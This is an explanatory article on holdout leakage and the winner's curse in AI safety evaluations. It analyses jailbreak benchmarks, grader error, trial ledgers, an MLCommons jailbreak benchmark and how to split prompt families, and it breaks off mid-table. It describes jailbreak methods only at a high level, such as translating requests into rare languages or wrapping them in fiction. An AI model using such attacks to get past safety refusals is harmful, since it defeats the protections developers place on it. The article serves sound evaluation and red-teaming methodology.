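# Holdout leakage in AI safety evaluations

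## What holdout leakage is and why the best of many scores is too high

Holdout leakage is the error of measuring how good a choice is on data that helped people make it. The usual protection is to divide the data into one part for making choices and another part, the holdout, for measuring the result. Leakage occurs when information from the holdout influences the choices anyway. The measured result is then partly luck and may not hold on new data. The wider term "data leakage" has a long history in machine learning and covers many ways for test information to reach a model. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) identified errors of this wider kind in 329 papers across 17 fields of science.

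AI safety evaluations are especially prone to holdout leakage because their builders must make many choices, often based on only a few dozen or a few hundred test items.

### The parts of a safety evaluation

A common kind of safety evaluation measures how often someone can get an AI system to do what its developer has forbidden. It starts with a list of harmful requests, such as asking for help building a phishing website. The system under test is usually a language model together with its settings, such as the developer's standing instructions and the amount of randomness in its replies. An attack, often called a jailbreak, is a procedure that rewrites the request or changes the settings to get the system to comply when it would otherwise refuse. A grader, which may be a person, a simple search for refusal phrases, or a second language model with written criteria, then decides whether each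 response counts as a violation. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attack gets a response that the grader counts as a violation. An attack that succeeds on 15 of 50 requests has a rate of 30%.

That 30% is an estimate, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) emphasizes. The 50 requests stand in for all the requests of that kind that an attacker might make, and the grader stands in for an ideal judgement of what counts as a violation.

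Kaur (2026) reports in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that developers publish such rates when they release models, and that regulators have begun to rely on them. Kaur also points out that, besides the model, the rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling, and that changing any of these changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

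The choice of grader can change a score enormously. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three models with 50 requests each. Attacks that translate the request into a less common language succeeded 96.0% of the time when the grader only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when a language model graded the replies against detailed criteria. Many of the replies that the first grader counted as successes only translated the request back into English.

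Eight attacks and three graders make 24 configurations for each model, even without varying the prompts or thresholds. Each configuration is a candidate, and so is each single attack, prompt, grader or threshold that an evaluator might pick over another. The datasets used to pick among candidates are small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, report that datasets usually contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and list studies that cut them to between 40 and 159.

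### Development set, holdout and contamination

The development set is the data people use to make choices about an evaluation. The holdout is data they keep out of every choice and use only to measure the result. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a comparison of graders, followed the proper order. It built a holdout of 42,899 examples from two outside benchmarks and opened it only after settling every choice of model on other data. Swapping one grader for another after seeing the holdout results would have turned the holdout into a second development set, even though its examples stayed the same.

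Holdout leakage can happen even if nobody sees the test items, because scores reveal information about them. Someone who submits a variant, keeps it if the score went up and then submits another learns a little about the test set from each score. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated score reports as a slow leak of information and gives the example of the ARC Prize, a competition in which AI systems solve abstract puzzles. By 2024 its organisers had reported about 10,000 scores against the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

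Contamination is a different problem, in which test items or close copies of them appear in a model's training data and so change the model. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), for example, base models reproduced unseen test questions, including a typo. Holdout leakage, as the term is used here, affects the evaluators' choices but not the model. *BAITBENCH* (2026) makes a similar distinction between the ways test information can reach a model: training and test samples from a common source, near-duplicates, or repeated queries to the evaluator. Repeated queries can leak information even when the training and test data have nothing in common.

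The distinction matters because contamination and holdout leakage need different remedies. The US standards agency NIST has started a programme that keeps its test data away from model developers, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* gives contamination as the reason. Secrecy works well against contamination, but it doesn't stop a person from scoring 50 variants on the secret data and reporting the best one. Conversely, an evaluator who fixes a single configuration in advance and runs it once on a famous public benchmark commits no holdout leakage, but the score may still be worthless because the model has memorised the answers.

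*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) measured both faults across 2,047 tabular datasets, using AUC, a score for how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Choosing among configurations by their test scores raised the reported AUC by 0.040 on average, and choosing the best of ten random seeds raised it by 0.045. Copies of test rows in the training data could add more than 0.07 in extreme settings. The gain from choosing the best seed disappeared at about 5,000 rows, as expected of a gain that was nearly all noise. These effect sizes come from tabular data and may not carry over to language models, but safety benchmarks have far fewer than 5,000 items.

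### Twenty attacks that are equally good

Suppose an evaluator has 20 attack configurations, each with a true success rate of 30%. The evaluator tests each one on 50 requests and reports the highest score.

A single score is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the true value, 30%. Its standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points, so a score of 24% or 36% would be unsurprising. The best of 20 scores tends to be too high, because choosing the highest score favors lucky errors. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true value. That is 12 points, which puts the best score at about 42%.

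The excess comes from picking the highest score. Nobody cheated, and each of the 20 scores was unbiased before the evaluator ranked them. Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the winning bidder in an auction is often the one who overestimated the prize most.

The expected maximum depends on the number of candidates, and the standard error depends on the number of requests. The maxima below follow from figures for normal noise in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026).

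| Candidates, all truly at 30% | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Winner's reported rate, 50 requests | Winner's reported rate, 500 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 38% | 32% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 40% | 33% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 42% | 34% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 45% | 35% |

The first few candidates inflate the best score the most. With 50 requests, trying five candidates already adds more than 7 points, while going from 20 candidates to 50 adds fewer than 3. An evaluator who "only tried a handful of prompts" therefore still has this problem. Using more requests reduces the excess slowly. With 500 requests, it is still about 4 points for 20 candidates. The excess varies inversely with the square root of the number of items, so *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

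Candidates usually differ in their true rates, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for the split. The lucky share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is the noise variance divided by the sum of the noise variance and the variance of the true rates. If the 20 true rates average 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner on 50 requests will score about 45%, but its true rate will be about 36%. The inflation, meaning the score on the data used for choosing minus the score on new data, is between 9 and 10 points.

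Choosing the top scorer still helped in that example, because the winner truly beats the average attack by 6 points. The winner's curse distorts the reported score much more than it harms the choice. Viakhirev and colleagues show this on real data, using eight configurations of one language model and 64 exam questions. The winning score was on average 3.09 points higher than the best configuration's true accuracy, but the winning configuration's own true accuracy was only 0.44 points lower than the best.

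Xu and colleagues measured this bias directly. On each of 14 benchmarks, they picked the top scorer on half of the tasks and scored it again on the other half. The first score was 2.38 points too high on average. They add that keeping a benchmark private does not prevent the bias, because it comes from sampling noise and not from knowledge of the tasks. Hu and Tang found a larger bias when searching for prompts on very small sets, with scores inflated by 13 to 20 points on 16 items.

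### When the candidates share the same requests

The 42% figure assumes that the 20 errors are independent, as if each attack had its own 50 requests. In practice, evaluators run every attack on the same 50 requests, so the errors are correlated. If the list happens to contain many requests that the system answers easily, all 20 scores will be high.

Each candidate's error has a part shared by all candidates and a part specific to that candidate. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so only the individual part can affect which candidate wins. If any two candidates' errors have a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected excess falls from 1.87 standard errors to 1.87 × √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the winner in the example scores about 39% instead of 42%, and at 0.9, about 34%. Twenty light rewordings of one prompt therefore produce less inflation than 20 unrelated attacks.

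Viakhirev and colleagues compared testing configurations on shared questions with giving each configuration its own. With 64 exam questions and eight configurations, the winning score was 3.09 points too high when all eight answered all 64, and 18.87 points too high when each answered a separate set of eight. Across their settings, the overestimate was typically nearly five times as large with separate questions. This is partly because a configuration's score has a smaller standard error with 64 questions than with eight. The shared design also requires eight times as many model runs, so it is worthwhile only where questions are scarcer than computing time, as is often the case for harmful requests that experts must write and check.

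Testing every attack on the same requests removes the shared part of the error from the comparison between attacks, but not from the reported score. In the 50-request example, at a correlation of 0.5, this shared error has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. It averages to zero over all the lists of requests that the evaluator might have drawn, but the evaluator has drawn only one, and that list can make every attack look weaker or stronger than it is.

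### Which way the error goes

An overfitted attack makes a system look weaker than it is on new requests, and an overfitted defence makes it look stronger. Suppose a developer tests 20 refusal prompts (instructions that tell a model what to decline) on 50 harmful requests, and each prompt's true rate of letting harmful requests through is 30%. The prompt that scores best will appear to let through only about 18%. A detector of harmful content will also look better than it is if someone tuned its threshold on the test data. A developer may release a system because of these inflated safety results.

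A defence can also overfit to the attacks used to train it. Beyer and colleagues describe R2D2, a defence trained against one attack that pushes the model towards a fixed opening phrase. It held up fairly well against other attacks that aim at the same phrases, but remained vulnerable to one that works differently.

The highest of the 20 scores in the example, 42%, overstates the chosen attack's success rate on new requests, which is 30%. It can also understate the risk from a real attacker, who may try all 20 attacks on one request and needs only one to work. That would happen almost every time if the attacks succeeded independently. Reporting the highest score is therefore not a cautious choice. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar confusion between one attempt and many in a published comparison where one attack had 392 responses per request to succeed with and its rival had one.

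Overstating a weakness can later lead to overstating safety. Suppose a developer picks the attack that scored 42%, makes a change to the model that has no effect, and reruns the attack on 50 new requests. The expected success rate is 30%, so the developer could report a 12-point improvement when the first score was simply high by chance.

A grader can make the measured violation rate too low by missing violations or too high by flagging harmless replies. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case of two systems that each produce violations half the time, with a grader that is right about 80% of the responses from each. On the first system, the grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 30% of harmless replies, which gives a measured rate of 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, which gives 46%. The measured rates differ by 14 points even though the systems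 are equally safe. An evaluator who tunes a grader on replies from one system or one attack learns the grader's error rates only on those replies.

Which grader is stricter can depend on the attack, so one can't simply pick the strict grader to be careful. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a trained classifier counted 94 successes in 150 for the translation attacks, while the language-model grader counted 4. For an attack that wraps requests in fiction, the classifier counted none and the language model counted 56.

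### The same problem in trading

Finance researchers encountered the winner's curse early because they could run trials with little effort but could not collect more past data. A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past market data. A computer can backtest thousands or millions of variants of a strategy on the same few years of prices. Bailey, Ger and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance*, judge strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is return divided by the variability of that return. They report that with five years of daily data and 45 independent variants, the best variant will more likely than not show a Sharpe ratio of at least 1.0, even if none has any merit.

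The calculation is the same as for the 20 attacks. Over five years, the estimated yearly Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of about 1/√5, or 0.45. The expected maximum of 45 standard normal draws is about 2.2, so the best of 45 worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.2 × 0.45, which is close to 1.

Bailey and colleagues also built a program that searches for the best trading rule on random prices, where no rule can work. Over 400 runs, the winning rules had Sharpe ratios centred on 0.9 for the prices used in the search and on zero for new random prices. They warn that splitting the data once does not guarantee protection against this, because a researcher who keeps trying rules will eventually find one that does well on both halves by chance. Traders must wait years for more price history to test on, but safety evaluators can write new requests,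 provided that these are of the same kind as the old ones.

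## Recording every choice made on the test data

Test data can influence the result of a safety evaluation at no fewer than eight points. The most obvious is when the evaluator picks the attack with the highest score. Deleting a confusing request, replacing a grader that misread a few replies, or stopping after a satisfying run also lets the test data influence the result.

| Choice | How results can steer it | Likely effect |
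|---|---|---|
| Filtering of requests | Dropping requests on which no attack works | Attacks look stronger |
| Attacks and their settings | Keeping the settings that produce the most violations | Attacks look stronger |
| System prompt and tools | Keeping the instructions that let the fewest harmful requests through | The system looks safer |
| Grader | Switching to the grader that agrees best with people on the test replies | The grader looks more accurate |
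| Threshold | Moving a detector's cut-off until its errors on the test data look acceptable | The detector looks more accurate |
| Systems compared | Adding or dropping a rival after seeing its score | The favoured system ranks higher |
| Exclusions | Checking only the surprising results for faults | The result moves towards what the evaluator expected |
| Moment of stopping | Rerunning or extending the test until the result is satisfactory | The result moves towards what the evaluator wanted |

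Choices made on the test data can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. An evaluator looking for the worst a model can do, for example, will keep the system prompt and tools that produce the most violations.

Filtering the test requests can change an attack's success rate a lot, even if the attack stays the same. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30 of 100 requests, and the evaluator then drops the 40 requests that no attack has broken because they seem uninformative. The rate rises from 30% to 50%. The filter may be justified, but the 50% applies only to requests that some attack has already broken, and a reader who sees only the final 60 can't know that.

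Excluding results can bias an evaluation when people look harder for faults in some results than in others, even though exclusions seem routine because every evaluation has server errors, garbled prompts and truncated replies. For example, an evaluator who rechecks only the replies that the grader counted as violations will remove false alarms but not find missed violations, so the measured violation rate can only fall.

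Deciding when to stop testing is also a choice made on the test data. If a system has a 20% chance of passing any single run of a test, and the runs are independent, it has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three. A developer who reruns the test after each failure and stops at the first pass has reported the best of several scores, even though the system and the test never changed.

### What a trial ledger must hold

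A trial ledger is a record of every candidate that anyone scored, including the discarded ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, comes close to recommending one in its best-practice document *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The document recommends that evaluators record what they changed at each iteration, why they changed it and how the results moved. It also recommends that they keep records of the settings they tried and discarded, and label each log as a debugging, development or final test run.

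Such records let an outsider follow how an evaluation came about. Correcting its result for the number of candidates tried takes somewhat more. For each run, the ledger needs:

- the full configuration, meaning the exact model version and hosting provider, the system prompt, tools, sampling settings, attack version, grader version and threshold;
- the requests used, and whether they belonged to the development set or the holdout at the time;
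- the grader's verdict on every single request, the number of attempts at each one, and the replies themselves;
- the earlier candidate from which this one descends, and the reason for the change;
- who saw the score and what they decided next, even if they abandoned the run.

Correcting for the winner's curse requires an estimate of how strongly the candidates' errors are correlated, which can only come from the individual verdicts. These are the records people most often throw away, because the total seems to be all that matters. In the earlier example of 20 attacks on 50 requests, an evaluator would need all 1,000 verdicts to estimate the correlation, not just the 20 totals. Keeping the replies also lets someone run a different grader over them later without querying the model again.

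It matters how each candidate was derived from earlier ones, because the number of candidates alone can mislead. Suppose one evaluator writes 50 prompts in advance, and another writes 50 one at a time, each in response to the last score. Both have tried 50 candidates, but the second evaluator has used information from the test data to write the prompts.

The evaluation software should record runs in the ledger automatically, because people forget unsuccessful runs and an automatic prompt optimiser can score more variants overnight than anyone would enter by hand. Software can't record every use of the holdout. A person who reads the holdout replies and then rewrites the grader's instructions has used the holdout without computing a score, so the ledger should also include who opened the data and when.

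### The MLCommons benchmark and its requests

Few published evaluations describe their choices fully enough for an outsider to examine each one. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from a consortium that builds benchmarks for AI systems, is an exception. It tested eight language models whose weights anyone can download on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories of harm. Each model received every request both as written and after an attack had rewritten it, and a grader made up of several language models judged the replies.

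The grader marked 11.08% of replies to plain requests as unsafe, compared with 18.65% of replies under attack. The paper calls this difference of 7.57 percentage points the resilience gap. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than in response to plain requests.

The requests came from AILuminate, MLCommons's general safety benchmark. It has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, divided between a public practice set and a private official set. Maple and colleagues used the practice set, which has about 12,000 prompts, and plan to use the official set in later releases. Because the practice set is public, developers can train on the plain requests, which would be contamination and could make the baseline look safer than it is. MLCommons keeps the rewritten versions secret, but this doesn't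 prevent training on the plain ones.

The authors cut 12,000 prompts to 264 in three steps. They first ran the practice prompts through 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe reply from at least two. They then ranked the remaining prompts in each category by how many systems had responded safely, and kept the top 75. Finally, two reviewers picked 24 per category, preferring requests that were short, clear and easy for the attacks to transform.

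Maple and colleagues based this choice on results, so it causes leakage if any of the 12 screening systems was also among the eight tested in the benchmark. They do not name the 12. They did collect new replies for the reported baseline, so a lucky reply during screening doesn't count towards the result. This safeguard helps less if a system was in both groups and tends to give the same reply again.

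The filter probably has a larger effect on what the rates measure. When most systems refuse a request, an attack has plenty of room to make their responses worse. The attacks are also well suited to requests that reviewers chose because they were easy to transform. Both features probably make the resilience gap larger than it would be on ordinary harmful requests. The authors caution that the requests are not a random sample of each hazard.

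The requests also show a sign of the winner's curse. To pass the filter, a request had to draw unsafe verdicts from at least two of 12 systems, or 16.7%. In the benchmark itself, the same requests drew unsafe verdicts only 11.08% of the time without an attack. For violent crime the figure was 1.56%, or three replies out of 192, when the screening rate would have predicted at least 32. The eight tested systems may be safer than the 12 used for screening, but chance and grader errors would also produce a drop. A grader that wrongly flags one safe reply in ten will flag two or more out of 12 safe replies about a third of the time, so a request could pass the filter without drawing any unsafe replies.

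### How the benchmark chose its attack settings

Most published attacks come with several settings. Maple and colleagues compared these on about 15 development prompts, roughly one for each category of harm, and kept the settings with the highest success rates across three models. They excluded those prompts from the benchmark results, so choosing the settings this way caused no leakage as far as the requests are concerned. The winning settings' scores on the development prompts were surely too high, but nobody reported those scores as the result.

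But fifteen prompts are very few for choosing between settings. If a setting has a true success rate of 30%, its score on 15 requests to one model has a standard error of about 12 points. Using three models reduces the noise somewhat, but the authors may still have passed over better settings. If so, the benchmark's attacks are weaker than they could have been, and the tested systems look safer than they are against a well-prepared attacker.

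The safeguard also covers only the requests. Settings can be overfitted to models as well as to prompts, so the authors had a rule that no model used to create or tune attacks could be among the tested systems. They broke this rule once, by using Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to write the prompts for one attack when a compressed version of the same model was among the eight tested systems. They noticed only after collecting the replies, and kept both the attack and the model.

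They then worked out how much harm this could have done. The attack supplied about one eleventh of the model's replies under attack. Even if it had succeeded every time, removing it would lower the model's unsafe rate by at most a tenth of the gap between that rate and 100%. For a model with an unsafe rate of 40%, that would be 6 percentage points. They report that the change would not move Qwen to a different grade.

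This bound covers one attack, but Qwen was also one of the three models used to choose settings for the attacks in general. All 11 attacks in the results may therefore fit Qwen better than they fit the other systems. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that this may make Qwen's gap too large, but their bound doesn't include the effect. Any such error also affects the 21-point average for the smaller models, because Qwen is one of only three models in that average.

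The other two models used for tuning, Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-R1, have newer relatives among the tested systems. The larger relatives, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both had lower unsafe rates under attack than without one, so their results give no sign that the settings suited those families especially well.

For the next release, MLCommons plans to compare the list of tested systems with a recorded list of every model used to build the attacks and the grader. It will match them by underlying model, not by the name a hosting service uses. A record of exact model versions would have caught the Qwen overlap before testing began.

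### One set of labels for several jobs

The benchmark's most serious leak involves the grader. People labelled 859 replies as safe or unsafe, and Maple and colleagues used these labels to compare candidate graders, find ambiguities in the grading rules, refine the attacks and choose the final grader. Measured against the same labels, the chosen grader passed 16.4% of unsafe replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as unsafe. Maple and colleagues call this the best balance among the candidates they tested.

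They describe no second set of labels for checking the winning grader. The two error rates are therefore in-sample, and the grader probably makes more errors of at least one kind on new replies of the same sort. The 859 replies are also less varied than their number suggests, because they came from just 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 systems. None came from two of the benchmark's attacks, which MLCommons added after freezing the labelled set.

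The labels also contain errors. Nine people independently judged whether 40 of the replies were unsafe and agreed well, with a reliability of 0.88. One person then labelled the other 819. Using the same labels to refine the attacks adds a further risk, because an attack setting could have looked strong only because that reviewer was strict about the kind of reply it tends to produce.

One can check whether the error rates fit the benchmark's results. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on measuring attacks, gives the standard formula for the effect of grader error. If α is the true share of unsafe replies, the expected measured share is

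measured = (share of unsafe replies caught) × α + (share of safe replies wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

With the MLCommons figures, this becomes 0.836α + 0.379(1 − α). Even if every reply were safe, the grader would label 37.9% of them unsafe. Yet it labeled only 18.65% unsafe under attack and 11.08% without an attack. Solving for α under attack gives −42%, which is impossible.

So the error rates from the 859 labelled replies can't hold for the benchmark's own replies. As long as the grader flags unsafe replies at least as often as safe ones, it must have wrongly flagged at most about 19% of the safe replies under attack and 11% without an attack. The rates probably differ because the labelled set holds more borderline cases, while the benchmark produces many plain refusals that any grader gets right. The published figures therefore can't be used to correct the benchmark's results, and the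 true unsafe rates remain unknown.

Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise, and rely more on comparisons between systems. These comparisons cancel only errors that affect all systems equally. Maple and colleagues say replies to attacks are harder to grade than replies to plain requests, so part of the 7.57-point gap could also come from grading errors.

### Systems, grades and exclusions

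MLCommons chose which systems to compare without using their results. It ranked the models available from one hosting service by downloads over the previous month, then went down the list, taking at most one model per company in each size class, which produced ten systems. Two dropped out because the hosting service changed what it offered, not because of their scores. This procedure protects against deliberately picking weak or strong systems for comparison, but readers can infer little about closed models from eight popular open ones.

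The benchmark also grades each system from poor to excellent, mostly by comparing its unsafe rate with that of a reference system. The boundaries between grades follow earlier releases, so nobody could adjust them to the new results. But the reference is whichever of the smaller models came second on the plain requests. If that model did well partly by luck, the other systems' grades suffer. With three such models, the second-place score is the middle one, which is less likely to be a fluke than the best or the worst.

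MLCommons ran 12 attacks but reported only 11 because it found during validation that the grader couldn't handle the other one. This is a sensible reason, but MLCommons made the choice after seeing how the grader performed, and it removed the only attack in its category. Leaving the attack out could have raised or lowered the 18.65%. MLCommons also replaced badly formed attack prompts with prompts from a different attack in the same category, which is harmless if it judged the prompts before seeing any replies.

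### What a report must disclose

MLCommons publishes its grading rules, the grader's measured error rates and each system's overall grade and gap. It withholds the attack prompts and code, the names of the attacks, and the models and instructions inside the grader. It does this because publishing working attacks would help people misuse AI systems, and because developers could train their models against the published prompts or tune them to score well with the grader. Authorised auditors can see the full records, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attack code.

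These are good reasons for hiding the prompts, but they don't extend to the counts. Maple and colleagues do not say how many attack settings or how many graders they compared, and without those numbers a reader can't estimate how much the choosing inflated anything. An evaluator can disclose all of the following without revealing a single attack:

- how many candidates they scored at each choice, including those they discarded;
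- which data they used for each choice, and whether any requests, models or labels also contributed to the final result;
- the rule for each filter, with the number of requests before and after it;
- the grader's error rates on labelled replies that played no part in choosing it;
- every exclusion, when they decided on it, and the result with and without it;
- the rule for stopping, and the date on which they fixed the design.

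Stanford AIMS Lab adds that reports should show how closely the grader agrees with people, separately for each system and each attack, and give margins of error that account for the grader's mistakes as well as sampling noise. Reports should also state how many attempts each attack had, because success rates can't be compared without that number.

Maple and colleagues do not publish each system's results by category of harm, because any margin of error they could give would reflect only sampling and leave out the grader's errors. They also note that 24 requests per category is a small sample, no matter how many attacks are applied to it.

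### What official guidance asks for

Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that evaluators who adjust prompts or settings should do so on data separate from the data used for the reported result. It calls failure to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in drawing out a model's abilities. It recommends three sets with no items in common: two to five items for manual exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. Nobody should look at the final set during tuning.

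The document describes these proportions as a rule of thumb. With a small dataset, they leave too few requests for a precise final score. If there are 100 harmful requests, the final set would have 20 to 30. At a true success rate of 30%, a score on 25 requests has a standard error of about 9 points. An evaluator with so few requests may do better to tune less and keep more for the final test.

The document mainly covers tests of what models can do, and it explicitly excludes red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. People who evaluate jailbreaks can still follow its advice on splitting data and keeping records.

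The Network built partly on a NIST draft, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a set of preliminary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST released the draft in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. Adoption is voluntary.

In Europe, the main text is a code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed, and xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

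That chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires developers to give the EU's AI Office all evaluation results relevant to understanding the most serious risks, and to explain how they ran and scored the tests and drew out the model's abilities. They must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and keep their documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. An official could probably use these requirements to request the discarded candidates, but the rules on reporting results don't mention those candidates.

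The chapter's guidance on held-out data focuses more on contamination. It requires evaluations to have "internal validity", which includes freedom from methodological flaws that could undermine the results. Its examples of how to show this include keeping test data out of the model's training, but not keeping it away from the people who tune the evaluation. The chapter's appendix on model evaluations tells developers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant malicious users could, including by adjusting prompts and tools. It sets no rule about which data to use when doing so. A developer who tried 100 prompts on a set of requests and reported the best score on those same requests would follow the appendix's instructions on tuning, but arguably wouldn't meet the requirement of internal validity.

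## Splitting prompts so that related ones stay together

Two sets of prompts can have no items in common and still be closely related. Safety prompts often come in families, whose members share a source, template, author, generating model or underlying request. For example, an evaluator may have five wordings of one request for a phishing email. If three are in the development set and two are in the holdout, an attack that happens to suit this request will do well on both, so the holdout score is not a fully independent check on the development score.

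A random split nearly always separates siblings. If an evaluator has 200 prompts in 40 families of five and puts a random half in the holdout, about 94% of the holdout prompts will have at least one sibling in the development set. If the development set gets 70% of the prompts, the figure is over 99%.

Datasets with different names can share prompts too. JailbreakBench is a popular set of 100 harmful requests, and *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) notes that 45% of them come from two older collections, AdvBench and TDC/HarmBench. Someone who uses AdvBench to choose an attack and then tests it on JailbreakBench may be testing it partly on the same requests.

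### What 200 related prompts are worth

Families also make a result less precise than the number of prompts suggests. Count each prompt as 1 if the response is a violation and 0 if it isn't, and call the variance of this outcome σ². Suppose any two prompts in a family have outcomes with a correlation of ρ, and prompts in different families are unrelated. The total for a family of m prompts then has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Adding these up over all families and dividing by the square of the number of prompts, n, gives the variance of the average:

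variance = (σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. With families of five and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 200 prompts therefore carry as much information as about 67 independent prompts (200 / 3).

A correlation of 0.5 is plausible for rewordings of the same request. If an attack has a success rate of 30%, this correlation means that it has a 65% chance of succeeding on one wording after succeeding on another, and a 15% chance after failing. The standard error of the success rate on all 200 prompts is then 5.6 percentage points. Treating the prompts as independent would give 3.2 points.

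Writing more wordings of the same requests barely helps. Ten wordings of each of the 40 requests would make 400 prompts, equivalent to about 73 independent ones, and no number of wordings could raise that equivalent above 80. Adding 40 new requests with five wordings each would also bring the total to 400 prompts, but these would be equivalent to about 133 independent ones.

An evaluator can estimate ρ from the individual verdicts in the trial ledger. If p is the overall success rate, the share of same-family pairs in which the attack succeeds on both prompts should be p² + ρp(1 − p), so counting those pairs gives an estimate of ρ. It's often easier to skip the formula and calculate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole families.

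Running more attacks or models on the same prompts adds records but no new requests. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, has 166,200 records from 1,662 combinations of model, attack and defence, but they cover only 100 harmful prompts.

Suppose an evaluator runs the 20 equally good attacks from earlier, each with a true success rate of 30%, on the 200 prompts. Each attack happens to suit some families and not others, and ρ is again 0.5. If the evaluator splits the prompts randomly in half and picks the attack that scores highest on the development set, that attack will score about 42% there and about 36% on the holdout, but it would score 30% on new families. Half of the inflation remains on the holdout because the winner happens to suit the families in the sample, and the same families are on both sides. If the evaluator instead puts 20 whole families on each side, the winner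 will score about 45% on the development set and 30% on the holdout. The development score is more inflated because it rests on fewer families, but the holdout score is now correct on average.

### How to make the split

The evaluator should first decide what must be new in the test set for the result to be meaningful in deployment. This decision determines which prompts must stay in the same split.

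| What will be new in use | What to keep on one side |
|---|---|
| The request | All wordings and all attacked versions of it |
| The template (fixed text wrapped around a request) | All prompts that use the template |
| The type of attack | All prompts made by attacks that work in the same way |
| The source dataset | All its prompts, and any copies in other datasets |
| The generating model | All prompts that this model wrote |

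Keeping related prompts together is much easier with a record of where each prompt came from. *SoK* combines 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and keeps a source label for each one. But some labels name collections that gathered prompts from elsewhere, so prompts with different labels can still come from the same original source.

Real attackers often use both new requests and new templates, but testing for both at once means discarding many prompts. Suppose an evaluator combines 40 requests with 10 templates to make 400 prompts, then reserves 10 requests and three templates for the holdout. The holdout has 30 prompts and the development set has 210. The evaluator has to leave out the other 160 because each pairs a reserved request with a development template or a development request with a reserved template.

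The next step is to find near-duplicates that the records don't reveal. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes a method from a vendor's evaluation of a detector for malicious prompts. The method cuts each prompt into overlapping five-character strings and compares prompts by Jaccard similarity, the number of different strings two prompts share divided by the number of different strings in the two together. MinHash finds similar pairs quickly, without comparing every pair. The method links pairs with a similarity of about 0.8 or more, then merges linked pairs into clusters.

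With this threshold, the method misses many reworded requests among short prompts and mostly finds shared templates among long ones. Replacing one six-letter word in a 60-character request changes 10 of the 56 strings, so the similarity drops to 0.70 and the method misses the pair. Two 2,000-character prompts that share a 1,900-character template have a similarity of about 0.90, even if the requests in them are completely different. An evaluator should compare the original requests before any attack has rewritten them, and track templates separately. Goehausen and Sousa also warn that their method misses heavy paraphrases, translations and encoded text, and they plan to add comparisons of meaning.

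Merging linked pairs can also make clusters too large. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go in one cluster even if A and C have little in common, and a long chain of such links can put much of a dataset in a single cluster. The evaluator then has to raise the threshold or use the deletion method from finance described below.

Each cluster then goes entirely to one side of the split. It's best to assign clusters at random within each category of harm, so that both sides have a similar mix. An earlier version of Goehausen and Sousa's method didn't balance harmful and harmless prompts across the groups, so the difference between their random and grouped results reflected imbalance as well as leakage. They fixed this, but they still use the random split for their headline scores and the grouped one only as a check.

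### Checking what similarity remains

After splitting, the evaluator should find the most similar development prompt for each holdout prompt and read the closest pairs. Preeti, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) did this in *TAP* for a language model they trained to refuse harmful requests. They had 2,851 harmful prompts for training and 144 held-out requests from HarmBench. They found no overlap when they compared the first 60 characters of each prompt. They then measured how close each held-out request was to its nearest training prompt, using a model that turns sentences with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers.

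| Similarity to the nearest training prompt | Held-out requests |
|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | 2 |
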